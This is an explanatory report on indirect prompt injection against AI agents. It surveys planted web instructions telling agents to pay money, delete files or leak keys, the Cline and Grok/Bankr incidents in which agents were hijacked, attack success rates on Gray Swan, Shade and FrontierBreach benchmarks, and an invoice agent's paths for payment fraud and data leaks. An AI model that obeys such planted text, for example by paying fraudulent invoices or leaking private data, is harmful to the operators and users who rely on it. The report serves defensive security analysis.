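Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) is a similar collection from the security company Forcepoint, which searched live sites for a few familiar phrases. Of the ten pages, two contained instructions for AI systems to give money, one to delete files, one to reveal a secret key and one to write a poem about corn. The page with the instruction about the key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

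In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documented two more deliberate campaigns. One used a site disguised as software documentation, which contained instructions for agents to pay $3 for a licence key. The site also offered the key for sale to human visitors. Zscaler traced it to an account with ten code repositories, each of which led to a similar site. The other campaign used a fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the real one. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects the low price of the licence key was deliberate. Banker says in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that such small payments can stay below both fraud-alert thresholds and an agent's spending limit.

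These collections overlap, so adding up their cases would overstate the number of attackers. The site with the $5,000 transfer request appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's list is also one of the sites Zscaler traced to the account behind the $3 licence.

None of these searches found an organisation's agent obeying planted text. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which planted text had fooled an advertising checker in use. Google judged the file-deletion commands it found unlikely to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the planted texts to 13 models that had been asked only to summarise a page. The models obeyed the text in 81 of 5,200 runs. Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it in an isolated environment with no real money. The agent paid for the licence when it ran on 4 of the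 26 models tested. The attacker's real cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but SC Media notes that none matched the amount the site requested.

### Confirmed losses

In at least two incidents, a company or developer directly involved has confirmed a loss. The full count may be higher, since no authority requires every victim to report such attacks publicly. But two is still few compared with the thousands of planted instructions.

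The first concerns Cline, which makes an AI programming tool. Anyone can file a bug report in its public code repository, and Cline used an AI agent to sort the reports. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that a stranger could take control of this agent through a report. The agent had no permission to release software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the nightly job that did (Willison, 2026). Whoever controlled the agent could alter those files to obtain the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. According to Willison, Cline had failed to deal promptly with a private warning.

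Eight days after the disclosure, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's package. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline replaced the version after about eight hours and revoked the credential. By then there had been about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may well be lower than the title of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) suggests, because one machine can download a package several times.

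Cline confirms that the credential was stolen and the release was unauthorised. The evidence that the thief got in through the bug-sorting agent is strong but less direct. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to the flaw Khan had disclosed. Another security company's report, listed as a source in the AI Incident Database, describes this kind of attack only as "suspected". Khan had tested the flaw on a copy of the repository and denied testing it on Cline's own.

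The damage was small because the intruder chose to do little with the access. Thousands of downloads delivered OpenClaw, which can control the computer it runs on, to users who had not asked for it. The same release could have included software that stole their files. The case also shows how quickly attackers can use a researcher's finding when the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw.

The second loss involved Grok, the AI system on the social network X, and Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in public posts. Bankr automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had opened one for Grok's. On 4 May 2026, someone got Grok to post a reply that contained a payment instruction, and Bankr's bot carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value of the transferred tokens at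 $155,000 to $200,000. A Bankr developer said that 80 percent of the funds had come back, which would leave about $31,000 to $40,000 unreturned at those prices.

The transfer is recorded on a public ledger, so there is little doubt that it happened. The steps leading to it are less certain, because the original post no longer exists and CryptoSlate reconstructed them from other people's posts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also qualifies most steps with "reportedly". According to these accounts, the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which expanded what Bankr allowed the wallet to do.

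An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one AI system from feeding commands to another. Bankr's developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent. An ordinary software change had undone a safe arrangement, as also happened with Hardy's compiler, where somebody added a permission rather than dropping a restriction. Bankr has since put in a stronger block.

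One incident hit a software project that let an agent read reports from anyone on the internet, and the other hit a wallet that a service had created for a chatbot. Neither is much like the supplier mailbox. They show that attacks can succeed outside tests, but they can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary company should expect to lose in a year.

### Why the record misleads in both directions

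Most of the people who search for these attacks work for companies that sell protection against them. This doesn't make their findings false, and the cases they publish can usually be checked, but some of their claims about those cases go beyond the evidence. Unit 42 discusses the "military glasses" page under a heading about the first real-world bypass of an AI advertising review, although it doesn't know of any checker that the page got past. Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but doesn't show an agent taking one. Zscaler describes the results from its own sandbox as "measurable real-world impact".

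Later accounts can leave out the remaining caveats. Freestone cites Google and Forcepoint for the claim that attackers are now carrying out prompt injection against AI systems in use, but Google had mostly found pranks and experiments. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data-governance products, and the article recommends controls at the data layer. Mascellino's news report on the Zscaler study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), says that the payments took place in a sandbox. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) lists the same study as an incident with "financial losses". An AI system generated that entry for the OECD's incident monitor, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. Counts based on a register like this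 will include some losses that did not occur.

There are equally good reasons to think the record misses real attacks. Common Crawl contains public web pages, but many of the agents that could do the most damage read email, internal documents and customer messages. Khodayari and colleagues also point out that a site can show planted text to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. And a search for typical phrases will miss attacks that don't use them, such as a false account number in an invoice.

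The small number of confirmed losses is weak evidence that losses are rare, because victims may stay silent or not know that they are victims. Both confirmed losses happened where outsiders could see them, one in a public software registry and the other on a public ledger. If the mailbox agent paid a fraudulent invoice, the company would probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody would learn that the agent had been manipulated unless somebody traced the account number to the email it came from. Even a company that worked this out would have little reason to announce it.

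The catalogue of vulnerabilities has gaps too. CVE numbers are most useful when customers have to install a fix and need to check whether they have done so. The vendor of a hosted assistant can fix a flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. Microsoft published a number for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to do, but many flaws in AI products never get one. The public knows about bunq's assistant because Blue41 published a case study. An operator who finds no entry for a product has learned very little about whether someone can manipulate it.

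## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Tests can show how often attacks on agents work, unlike the public record, because the testers plant every attack and check every outcome. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker gets what they wanted. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rates published between July and September 2026 range from zero, in a browser test with safeguards on, to 91 percent, in a coding test with safeguards off. Both can be accurate because the tests count different things and use attackers of very different strength, so an operator can learn little about the model from only one of these rates.

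### What a success rate counts

Each scenario in these tests is a small simulated workplace with an agent, some tools, an ordinary task, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful action that counts as a successful attack. A scenario modelled on the supplier mailbox might let the attacker write one email and count the attack as successful if the agent sends a payment to a particular account. The testers run each scenario many times, usually with different attack texts.

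Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of 10 scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all in the same two scenarios. The success rate is 2 percent per attempt and 20 percent per scenario. The rate per attempt describes an attacker who gets one chance, while the rate per scenario describes one who can keep trying. A stranger can send the supplier mailbox fifteen emails, so the rate per attempt understates the risk there. A rate per scenario is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per scenario, since more attempts can only raise it.

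The strength of the attacker matters even more. AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues used to test false data, dates from 2024 and is the most widely used test of prompt injection, according to the company TinyFish. It measures the attack success rate and how much of its ordinary work the agent completes with and without an attack under way. It includes ordinary work because an agent that refused to read any email would resist every attack but be useless. TinyFish objects, however, that AgentDojo cannot show what happens when a real adversary studies a defence and finds a way around it.

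In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that existing attacks hijacked an agent in AgentDojo 11 percent of the time, while new attacks that testers developed for the purpose raised the rate to 81 percent. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to how the target or its defence behaves. A rate measured without adaptive attacks mostly shows how well a model handles attacks that its developer could have seen in advance.

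Testers also have to decide whether to leave the product's safeguards on. Many companies add filters that inspect a model's inputs and block some of its outputs. Testers can turn these filters off to measure how well the model resists attacks on its own, or leave them on to test something closer to what customers get. A comparison between two companies' models can mislead if only one was tested with its filters on.

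Finally, most figures for the leading models come from their developers, who choose the tests and decide whether to publish the results. The figures appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model, but developers don't agree on what to include. Google and Meta put no such figure in theirs. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. The two scores look nearly the same, but if the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose roughly eighteenfold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent. The technology news site VentureBeat warns against comparing this score with the 31.5 percent that Anthropic reported from a browser test, because OpenAI used known attacks on one type of connection and Anthropic used an attacker that adapted.

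Some figures cited in this debate do not measure prompt injection. In an article about prompt injection as a security metric, VentureBeat cites an outside test in which the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3 to 78.5 percent in longer conversations. That test measured jailbreaking, so it is weak evidence of whether a stranger's email can redirect an agent.

### Gray Swan's competition and benchmark

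The best public comparison between companies' models comes from a contest in which the AI security firm Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could manipulate agents through the data they read. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts, about 3 percent, succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes, wrote up the results.

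The attack success rate varied from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates leave out attacks that worked but were obvious. They also average the results of skilled attackers with those of casual ones. More worryingly, Gray Swan found that participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, which suggests that they still had new attacks to try when it ended.

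Gray Swan then worked with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to build a benchmark, a standard test that anyone can repeat on new models. It used 28 new scenarios in which an agent wrote code, called tools or operated a computer through its screen. The harmful actions included leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. The builders kept 1,130 of the attacks that participants found, choosing ones that tended to work on several models.

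Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that attacks on the model succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent of the time within fifteen attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 percent and 20.0 percent, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than fifteen against Opus 5. Within fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 30.4 and 43.9 percent of the time against two other versions of GPT-5.6, and 16.5 percent of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer.

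Anthropic had an interest in publishing this comparison, but the set-up did not favour its models in every respect. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as offered to the public, possibly with safeguards. However, the attacks work best on the models that contestants were trying to break, which favours models they did not target. Anthropic acknowledges this and flagged the July result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable, because contestants had attacked that model directly.

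By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attacks on Opus 5 succeed 0.4 percent of the time with one attempt and 4.8 percent within fifteen, about twice the July figures. Much of the test had changed since July, so the rise doesn't mean that the model had become weaker, and a July figure for one model can't fairly be compared with a September figure for another.

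Fable 5.1 did best in the September round, with attackers succeeding 0.1 percent of the time in one attempt and 1.0 percent within fifteen. Most of its failures came when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use. An agent like the one in the supplier mailbox, which calls tools to search mail and queue payments, most resembles the tool-use scenarios. The strongest model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2 percent, and most of the rest fell between 24 and 53 percent.

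### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic's coding test shows why using this formula to estimate the danger of repeated attempts from the success rate of one can give badly wrong results.

The test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade had trained on the test's 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models before making 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 5. In July, with safeguards off, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56 percent.

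With *p* at 0.0056 and *n* at 200, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of breaking any given scenario, so Shade should have broken about 27 of the 40. It broke 13. About 1.7 percent of attempts worked in those scenarios, three times the overall rate, and none worked in the other 27.

The computer-use test, in which the model looks at a screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, gave an even more lopsided result. Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios, and 0.54 percent of them succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in thirteen worked. The other 13 scenarios had none, so the 0.54 percent average does not describe any single scenario. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one success.

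Many set-ups seem to resist even a persistent attacker, but a low average success rate can hide weak ones, and operators can't tell from the published results whether theirs is among them. Even 200 failed attempts don't prove that a scenario is safe. If one attempt in 200 would succeed on average, an attacker would still fail 200 times in a row about 37 percent of the time.

The formula becomes less accurate as attempts increase against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts, which is close, but 99 percent for a hundred, which is far too high. By then, the attacker had probably broken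 most of the weak scenarios and was wasting attempts on the others.

These figures also show how easily people can lose track of what a rate measures. VentureBeat assigns the same three numbers to coding environments, but then gives 4.7 percent as the model's score on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 12.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9 percent for GPT-5.1. The Decoder's description is probably the right one. Either way, 4.7 percent is much higher than the 0.5 percent the same model scored in the competition, mainly because the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong, while the competition counted everyone's attempts.

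### How one model went from 0.56 to 91 percent

In the September card, Anthropic repeated the coding test on Opus 5 and added a stronger version of Shade. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which means it writes out its reasoning before acting. The probes are a safeguard that flags content in tool results that looks like a planted instruction.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 in coding | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
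|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

In the September test, the original attacker broke 27 scenarios, which matches the formula's prediction for July only by coincidence. The most likely reason for the increase is that Opus 5 often wasn't the model answering. Anthropic now runs these tests with classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity work, and when one of them triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 handled 57 percent of the answered requests in the test of Opus 5 and 95 percent in the test of Fable 5.1.

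Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26 percent of the time on that test, but none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 resists every attack, because classifiers had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking to an older model, and those may have included the most effective attacks. Customers buy the whole system, including the older model, so the overall rate still matters to them. The classifiers were a safeguard against hacking requests, but they had made the product easier to manipulate. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

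Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker succeeded against both Opus 5 and the older model, so replacing the model doesn't explain the 91 percent. Gray Swan had trained this attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke every scenario with or without the probes, though far fewer attempts succeeded with them on. Fable 5.1 held up better, at 56.87 percent without probes and 12.80 percent with them. The older Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without probes, 19.47 percent, so a newer or more capable model isn't always harder to manipulate.

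Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, since Shade had practised on the same scenarios used to test it. That is a reasonable objection to treating 91 percent as the risk of using Opus 5. The same objection applies to the July figure of 0.56 percent, because the original attacker had the same advantage. The July figure also partly reflected how good that version of Shade was, and a better version appeared within six weeks.

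Settings can affect how often attacks succeed as much as the choice of model does. Gray Swan found that its earlier "without thinking" tests of the newest Claude models had left thinking on because the default had changed. For computer use, the July card reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.39 percent of the time without thinking. The corrected rate was 3.57 percent, with attacks succeeding in 4 of 14 scenarios, compared with 0.18 percent and one scenario with thinking on. The effect was much smaller in coding. An operator who turns thinking off to save time or money should look for results measured with thinking off.

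### A weakness outside the usual tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But Anthropic also warns there that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts.

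An employee might paste a supplier's email into a chat with the agent and ask for a summary. The email is untrusted because the supplier wrote it, but it now sits inside the user's message. If the agent had fetched the same email through a tool, the role marker would show that the text didn't come from the user. With pasted text, the model has to work out from the words alone where the employee's request ends and the supplier's text begins. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests this is hard because models rely heavily on how a text sounds, even when the marker is correct.

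Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the behaviour as a step back from both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 for vetted users. Digital Matters looked for a figure for the size of the change and found none. It also credits Anthropic with including the problem in the card's opening summary, beside the good results, when it could easily have left it out.

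*Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers (Claude Platform Docs), lists the behaviour among the problems developers may notice and recommends marking pasted text in the user's message. The marking should help the model tell pasted text from the user's own words, but no software enforces the distinction. An operator who allowed only agents with a low attack success rate on fetched content could approve Opus 5.5 and miss the weakness that the operator's own staff will trigger most often.

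### FrontierBreach and the newest models

For models released later in the autumn, the widest comparison is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers 22 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. PromptArmor started from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found. In one task, an agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

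Attack success rates ranged from 2.4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. Gemini 4 Argon had the second-lowest rate at 4.3 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 were both at 10.0 percent. The average for the 21 models in the original release was 34.9 percent. Some companies had improved quickly, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both at 33.3 percent, far below Grok 4.5.

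PromptArmor sells AI security and assesses AI vendors, so it gains when customers think that agents are easy to attack. It presents high success rates as a selling point of the benchmark, claiming the highest rates against every provider's top models and the only known successes against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic gains when customers think that its models are hard to attack. The two companies agree that Opus 5 is much harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol, on both FrontierBreach and the Gray Swan benchmark, which makes that result more convincing. But Anthropic's statement in September that all Claude models were substantially more robust than other leading models looks out of date, because both versions of Gemini 4 now have a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.2 on FrontierBreach.

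The order at the top is less certain than it looks in a ranked list. PromptArmor's margins of error are 2.2 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 2.9 for Gemini 4 Argon, so their ranges overlap. The published rates all fit whole numbers out of 210, which would mean five successful attacks on one model and nine on the other. The label "k=5" on the results could mean success in any of five attempts or an average over five attempts, and the two would compare quite differently with Gray Swan's rate for a single attempt.

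PromptArmor may have made the Claude results worse by running every model at medium effort, which limits how much a model thinks. Claude Opus 5 uses high effort by default, and different companies' "medium" settings need not involve the same amount of thinking. FrontierBreach is still a useful check on the very low figures in the system cards. On long office tasks, with attacks that the model's developer had not chosen, Opus 5 failed about one time in ten.

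### From a success rate to a risk

Every rate in these tests measures how likely an attack is to work if it reaches the agent. Most emails and web pages contain no attack, so an agent that falls for 10 percent of attacks will go wrong in far fewer than 10 percent of its tasks. The risk to an organisation also depends on how often somebody tries an attack, whether the agent reads the planted text, and what the agent can do afterwards.

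Several features of the tests make attacks look easier than they are in practice. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the operator's instructions or which tools the agent has, and an operator may notice a long run of strange emails. In the browser test, Anthropic also chose situations where the agent was certain to encounter the attack. Some tests turn off safeguards that customers often have.

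An operator can't count on a long run of clumsy attempts as a warning, because an attacker can practise in private. The attacker can rent the same commercial model, build a rough copy of a supplier mailbox and fail thousands of times without the operator knowing. The operator sees only the email that worked in rehearsal, though it may still fail against the real agent, whose instructions differ.

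Tests can also make attacks look harder than they are, mainly by leaving some out. The Gray Swan and Shade tests concentrate on planted instructions, but Choi and colleagues found that false data fooled GPT-5.2 far more often than planted instructions did. An agent that manages a mailbox could score perfectly on these tests and still pay a fraudulent invoice. The tests would also miss persuasion over several weeks and notes that corrupt an agent's memory.

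Anthropic's own figures imply that most attack texts would compromise none of the agents that read them, although it warns that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. But the same text often has the same effect on agents that run on the same model, so an attacker who finds one of the rare texts that work may be able to use it against many organisations at once. An average success rate of 0.2 percent could mean that attacks occasionally succeed against every agent, or that two texts in a thousand succeed against nearly all of them. The second possibility is worse for everyone who uses that model, but the average is the same in both cases.

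An operator can reduce some of this uncertainty by testing its own agent with its real instructions and tools but fake accounts and data, and by having skilled people revise the attacks as they go. The operator should record every attempt, including failed ones, and report the result for each task separately. Even a good result will become outdated, as the two versions of Shade showed. An attack that works once in fifty tries matters much more for an agent that can send payments than for one that can only draft replies.

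## Mapping what an agent reads and what it can reach

An operator can find out what its agent could do if a stranger's email manipulated it, even though the operator can't know whether the next one will. The operator lists what the agent reads, what private data it can open and what actions it can take, then looks for routes that connect them. The resulting map doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or on which model runs the agent, so it stays useful when attack success rates change.

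Suppose the company with the supplier mailbox has built an invoice agent and hasn't yet set any boundaries around it. The agent reads supplier emails and their attached PDF invoices, looks up purchase orders, prepares payments and replies to suppliers. To prepare a payment, it enters an amount and an account number in a queue, and the accounts system pays everything in the queue each night. The agent uses an accounts clerk's login because that was the quickest way to connect it. Nobody checks its payments or emails before they go out.

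### Three lists and the paths between them

The first list records everything that can enter the agent's context window and who can write to each of these sources. Who can write to a source matters much more than where it is stored. An internal database is a trusted source only if no outsider can fill in any of its fields. Writers can also mislead an agent without meaning to. Lecture slides from UT Austin include accidents and stale files among the things that can steer an agent, and an old price list could easily mislead this agent.

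The map should next list all the private data the agent can open, whether or not its task requires it. The invoice agent usually needs only one supplier's emails at a time, but its mail tool searches the whole mailbox, so the entry should read "all correspondence with all suppliers".

The last list covers every action that changes something or sends something out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording the expected effect of each action, because approving a familiar service does not mean approving everything it can do. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An inventory that listed only "can make payments" would omit that commitment.

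Operators can easily miss some of the ways an agent can send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) notes that a tool can leak data by making any web request, even one that loads an image, or by offering a link for the user to click. Some suppliers send a download link instead of a PDF. If the invoice agent could open such links, the download tool would belong among the actions as well as the sources, because the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, suggests judging each tool by the data it can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside, so one tool can appear in all three lists.

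The operator then traces paths from the sources to the private data and the actions. Security engineers call this source-sink analysis. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In ordinary software, an engineer can follow a value through the code to see where it ends up, but any source an agent reads can influence any of its actions while the source's text is in the context window. The operator should therefore assume that a path exists unless software outside the model blocks it.

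*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) supports tracing to these two endpoints. It argues that any prompt injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was never granted. This is nearly right, but the invoice agent is already allowed to queue payments, so it can do harm by queuing one to a false account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls attacks that use false data in this way "judgment manipulation". The operator should therefore also record where the amount, recipient and account number for each permitted action come from.

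OpenAI compares paths by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before somebody or something else makes an independent decision. For the invoice agent, that includes the largest payment the accounts system will accept, because nothing checks the queue before the nightly run.

### What a first draft misses

A first list of the invoice agent's sources would probably include emails, PDFs and purchase orders. These come with smaller pieces of text that somebody else chose, such as the subject line, the sender's display name and the file name of an attachment. The attack on bunq's assistant arrived in the description line of a bank transfer, which few people would think of as a document.

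People mapping what an agent reads also often overlook comments. When suppliers comment on their purchase orders through a web portal, the orders contain text from outside, even though the company created and stores them. Willison describes the same problem in a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The tool could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes that could leak the private code.

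An outsider may be able to put text in a shared calendar by sending an invitation, even though the calendar looks internal. Shared documents have the same weakness. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had changed the behaviour of OpenAI's Atlas browser agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. Calendars also contain private data, so they belong both in the list of inputs that outsiders can write to and in the list of private data the agent can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot whose permissions are too broad because it can see everyone's meetings.

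Operators may also leave other agents out of the inventory of what an agent reads, because their messages come from inside the company. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose output other agents gradually come to trust. A cautious operator would treat an agent's output as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy thing that agent reads. For example, if a second agent summarises supplier complaints for the invoice agent, the operator would treat the summary as supplier text.

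Inherited staff permissions may be the most dangerous thing to leave off the map, because they don't appear in any description of what the agent is for. The invoice agent uses the login of a clerk who can open a folder of contracts and change suppliers' bank details. Its connector to the accounts system can edit supplier records as well as look up purchase orders. The agent therefore has both the tool and the permission to edit those records, although nobody decided that it should.

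In the procurement scenario, which the Australian Signals Directorate invented as an illustration, a company gives its agent broad access to finance, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity took every action. The scenario is not evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it suggests that the operator should compile the inventory from the account's actual permissions and the connector's full list of functions, since the agent's instructions will cover only the intended ones.

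### The invoice agent's map

With those gaps filled, the map has twelve entries. The last column marks the three most dangerous paths: the payment path, the leak path and the record path.

| What the agent can use | List | Who can write to it, or what it exposes or changes | Dangerous path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails, including subject lines and display names | Source | Anyone who knows the address | Start of all three |
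| PDF invoices and their file names | Source | Anyone who can email the address | Start of all three |
| Comments on purchase orders | Source | Staff, and suppliers through the portal | |
| Shared team calendar | Source and private data | Staff, and anyone who can send an invitation | |
| Summaries from the complaints agent | Source | Indirectly, anyone who complains | |
| Questions from the accounts team | Source | Employees, who may paste in supplier text | |
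| Full mailbox history | Private data and source | Prices, disputes and bank details for all suppliers | Leak |
| Purchase orders | Private data and source | What the company buys, from whom and at what price | Leak |
| Contracts folder (inherited from the clerk) | Private data | Terms agreed with every supplier | Leak |
| Queue a payment | Action | Sends money to any account the same night | Payment |
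| Send an email | Action | Reaches any address, in the company's name | Leak |
| Edit a supplier's record (inherited from the clerk) | Action | Changes where later payments go | Record |

The payment path runs from an email or invoice directly to the payment queue. A planted instruction could trigger a fraudulent payment, but so could a false account number on an otherwise ordinary invoice.

On the leak path, an email leads the agent to look up information about other suppliers and include it in a reply. The agent replies to strangers all day, so another such reply would not look odd in the log. A competitor of the printing firm might pay well for the firm's prices.

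The record path ends with a change to a supplier's bank details. One successful email could redirect every later payment meant for that supplier, including payments that employees prepare by hand, until somebody notices. If completed, this path may have the largest effect of the three. The company gains nothing by taking this risk, because none of the agent's tasks involves editing records.

Other paths exist. For example, suppliers can start all three through their comments, but far fewer people can write those comments than can send an email. The operator has to judge which paths to mark, and another company might reasonably mark different ones.

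The map also goes out of date. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and advises keeping the new function switched off until its owner has reviewed it. A rewrite can also quietly remove an old restriction, as happened in the Bankr case. Each entry therefore needs a date and a person responsible for it. OpenAI also recommends reviewing tools in combination, since a tool that reads sensitive data and a tool that sends messages can each pass review alone but together make it possible to leak that data.

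### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison proposed a quick test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. An agent has the "lethal trifecta" if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send that data out. An attacker can then trick the agent into fetching the data and sending it to them.

A model may follow instructions in the untrusted content it reads, so an attacker who writes that content can tell it to send them private data. The theft works only if the same agent can open the data, take in the attacker's text and get a message out of the company. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model would follow all of the attacker's instructions.

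Willison found that vendors had usually fixed this kind of flaw by blocking the route by which data left. A vendor can do that for its own product, but not for separate tools that a customer combines. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, makes such combinations easy to build. A company could add a mail tool in March and a web tool in June, completing the trifecta without anyone deciding to.

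The invoice agent has all three parts. It reads strangers' emails, can search the company's correspondence and contracts, and can write to any address. Removing its ability to send email would close the leak path as drawn, but the operator would have to check for other ways for data to get out. If payments carry a reference line, for instance, the recipient can read whatever the agent puts there.

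The payment and record paths would remain open, since a payment can reach the wrong account without any private data leaving the company. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, and that prompt injection against agents with tools carries other, "even nastier" risks. An operator who clears an agent because it lacks one part of the trifecta has ruled out data theft but learned little about those other risks.

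### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, widened the test to include those risks. It was inspired by the trifecta and by a rule that the developers of Chromium, the browser project behind Google's Chrome, use for code that handles untrusted input. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

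- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a record or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs another reliable way to check them.

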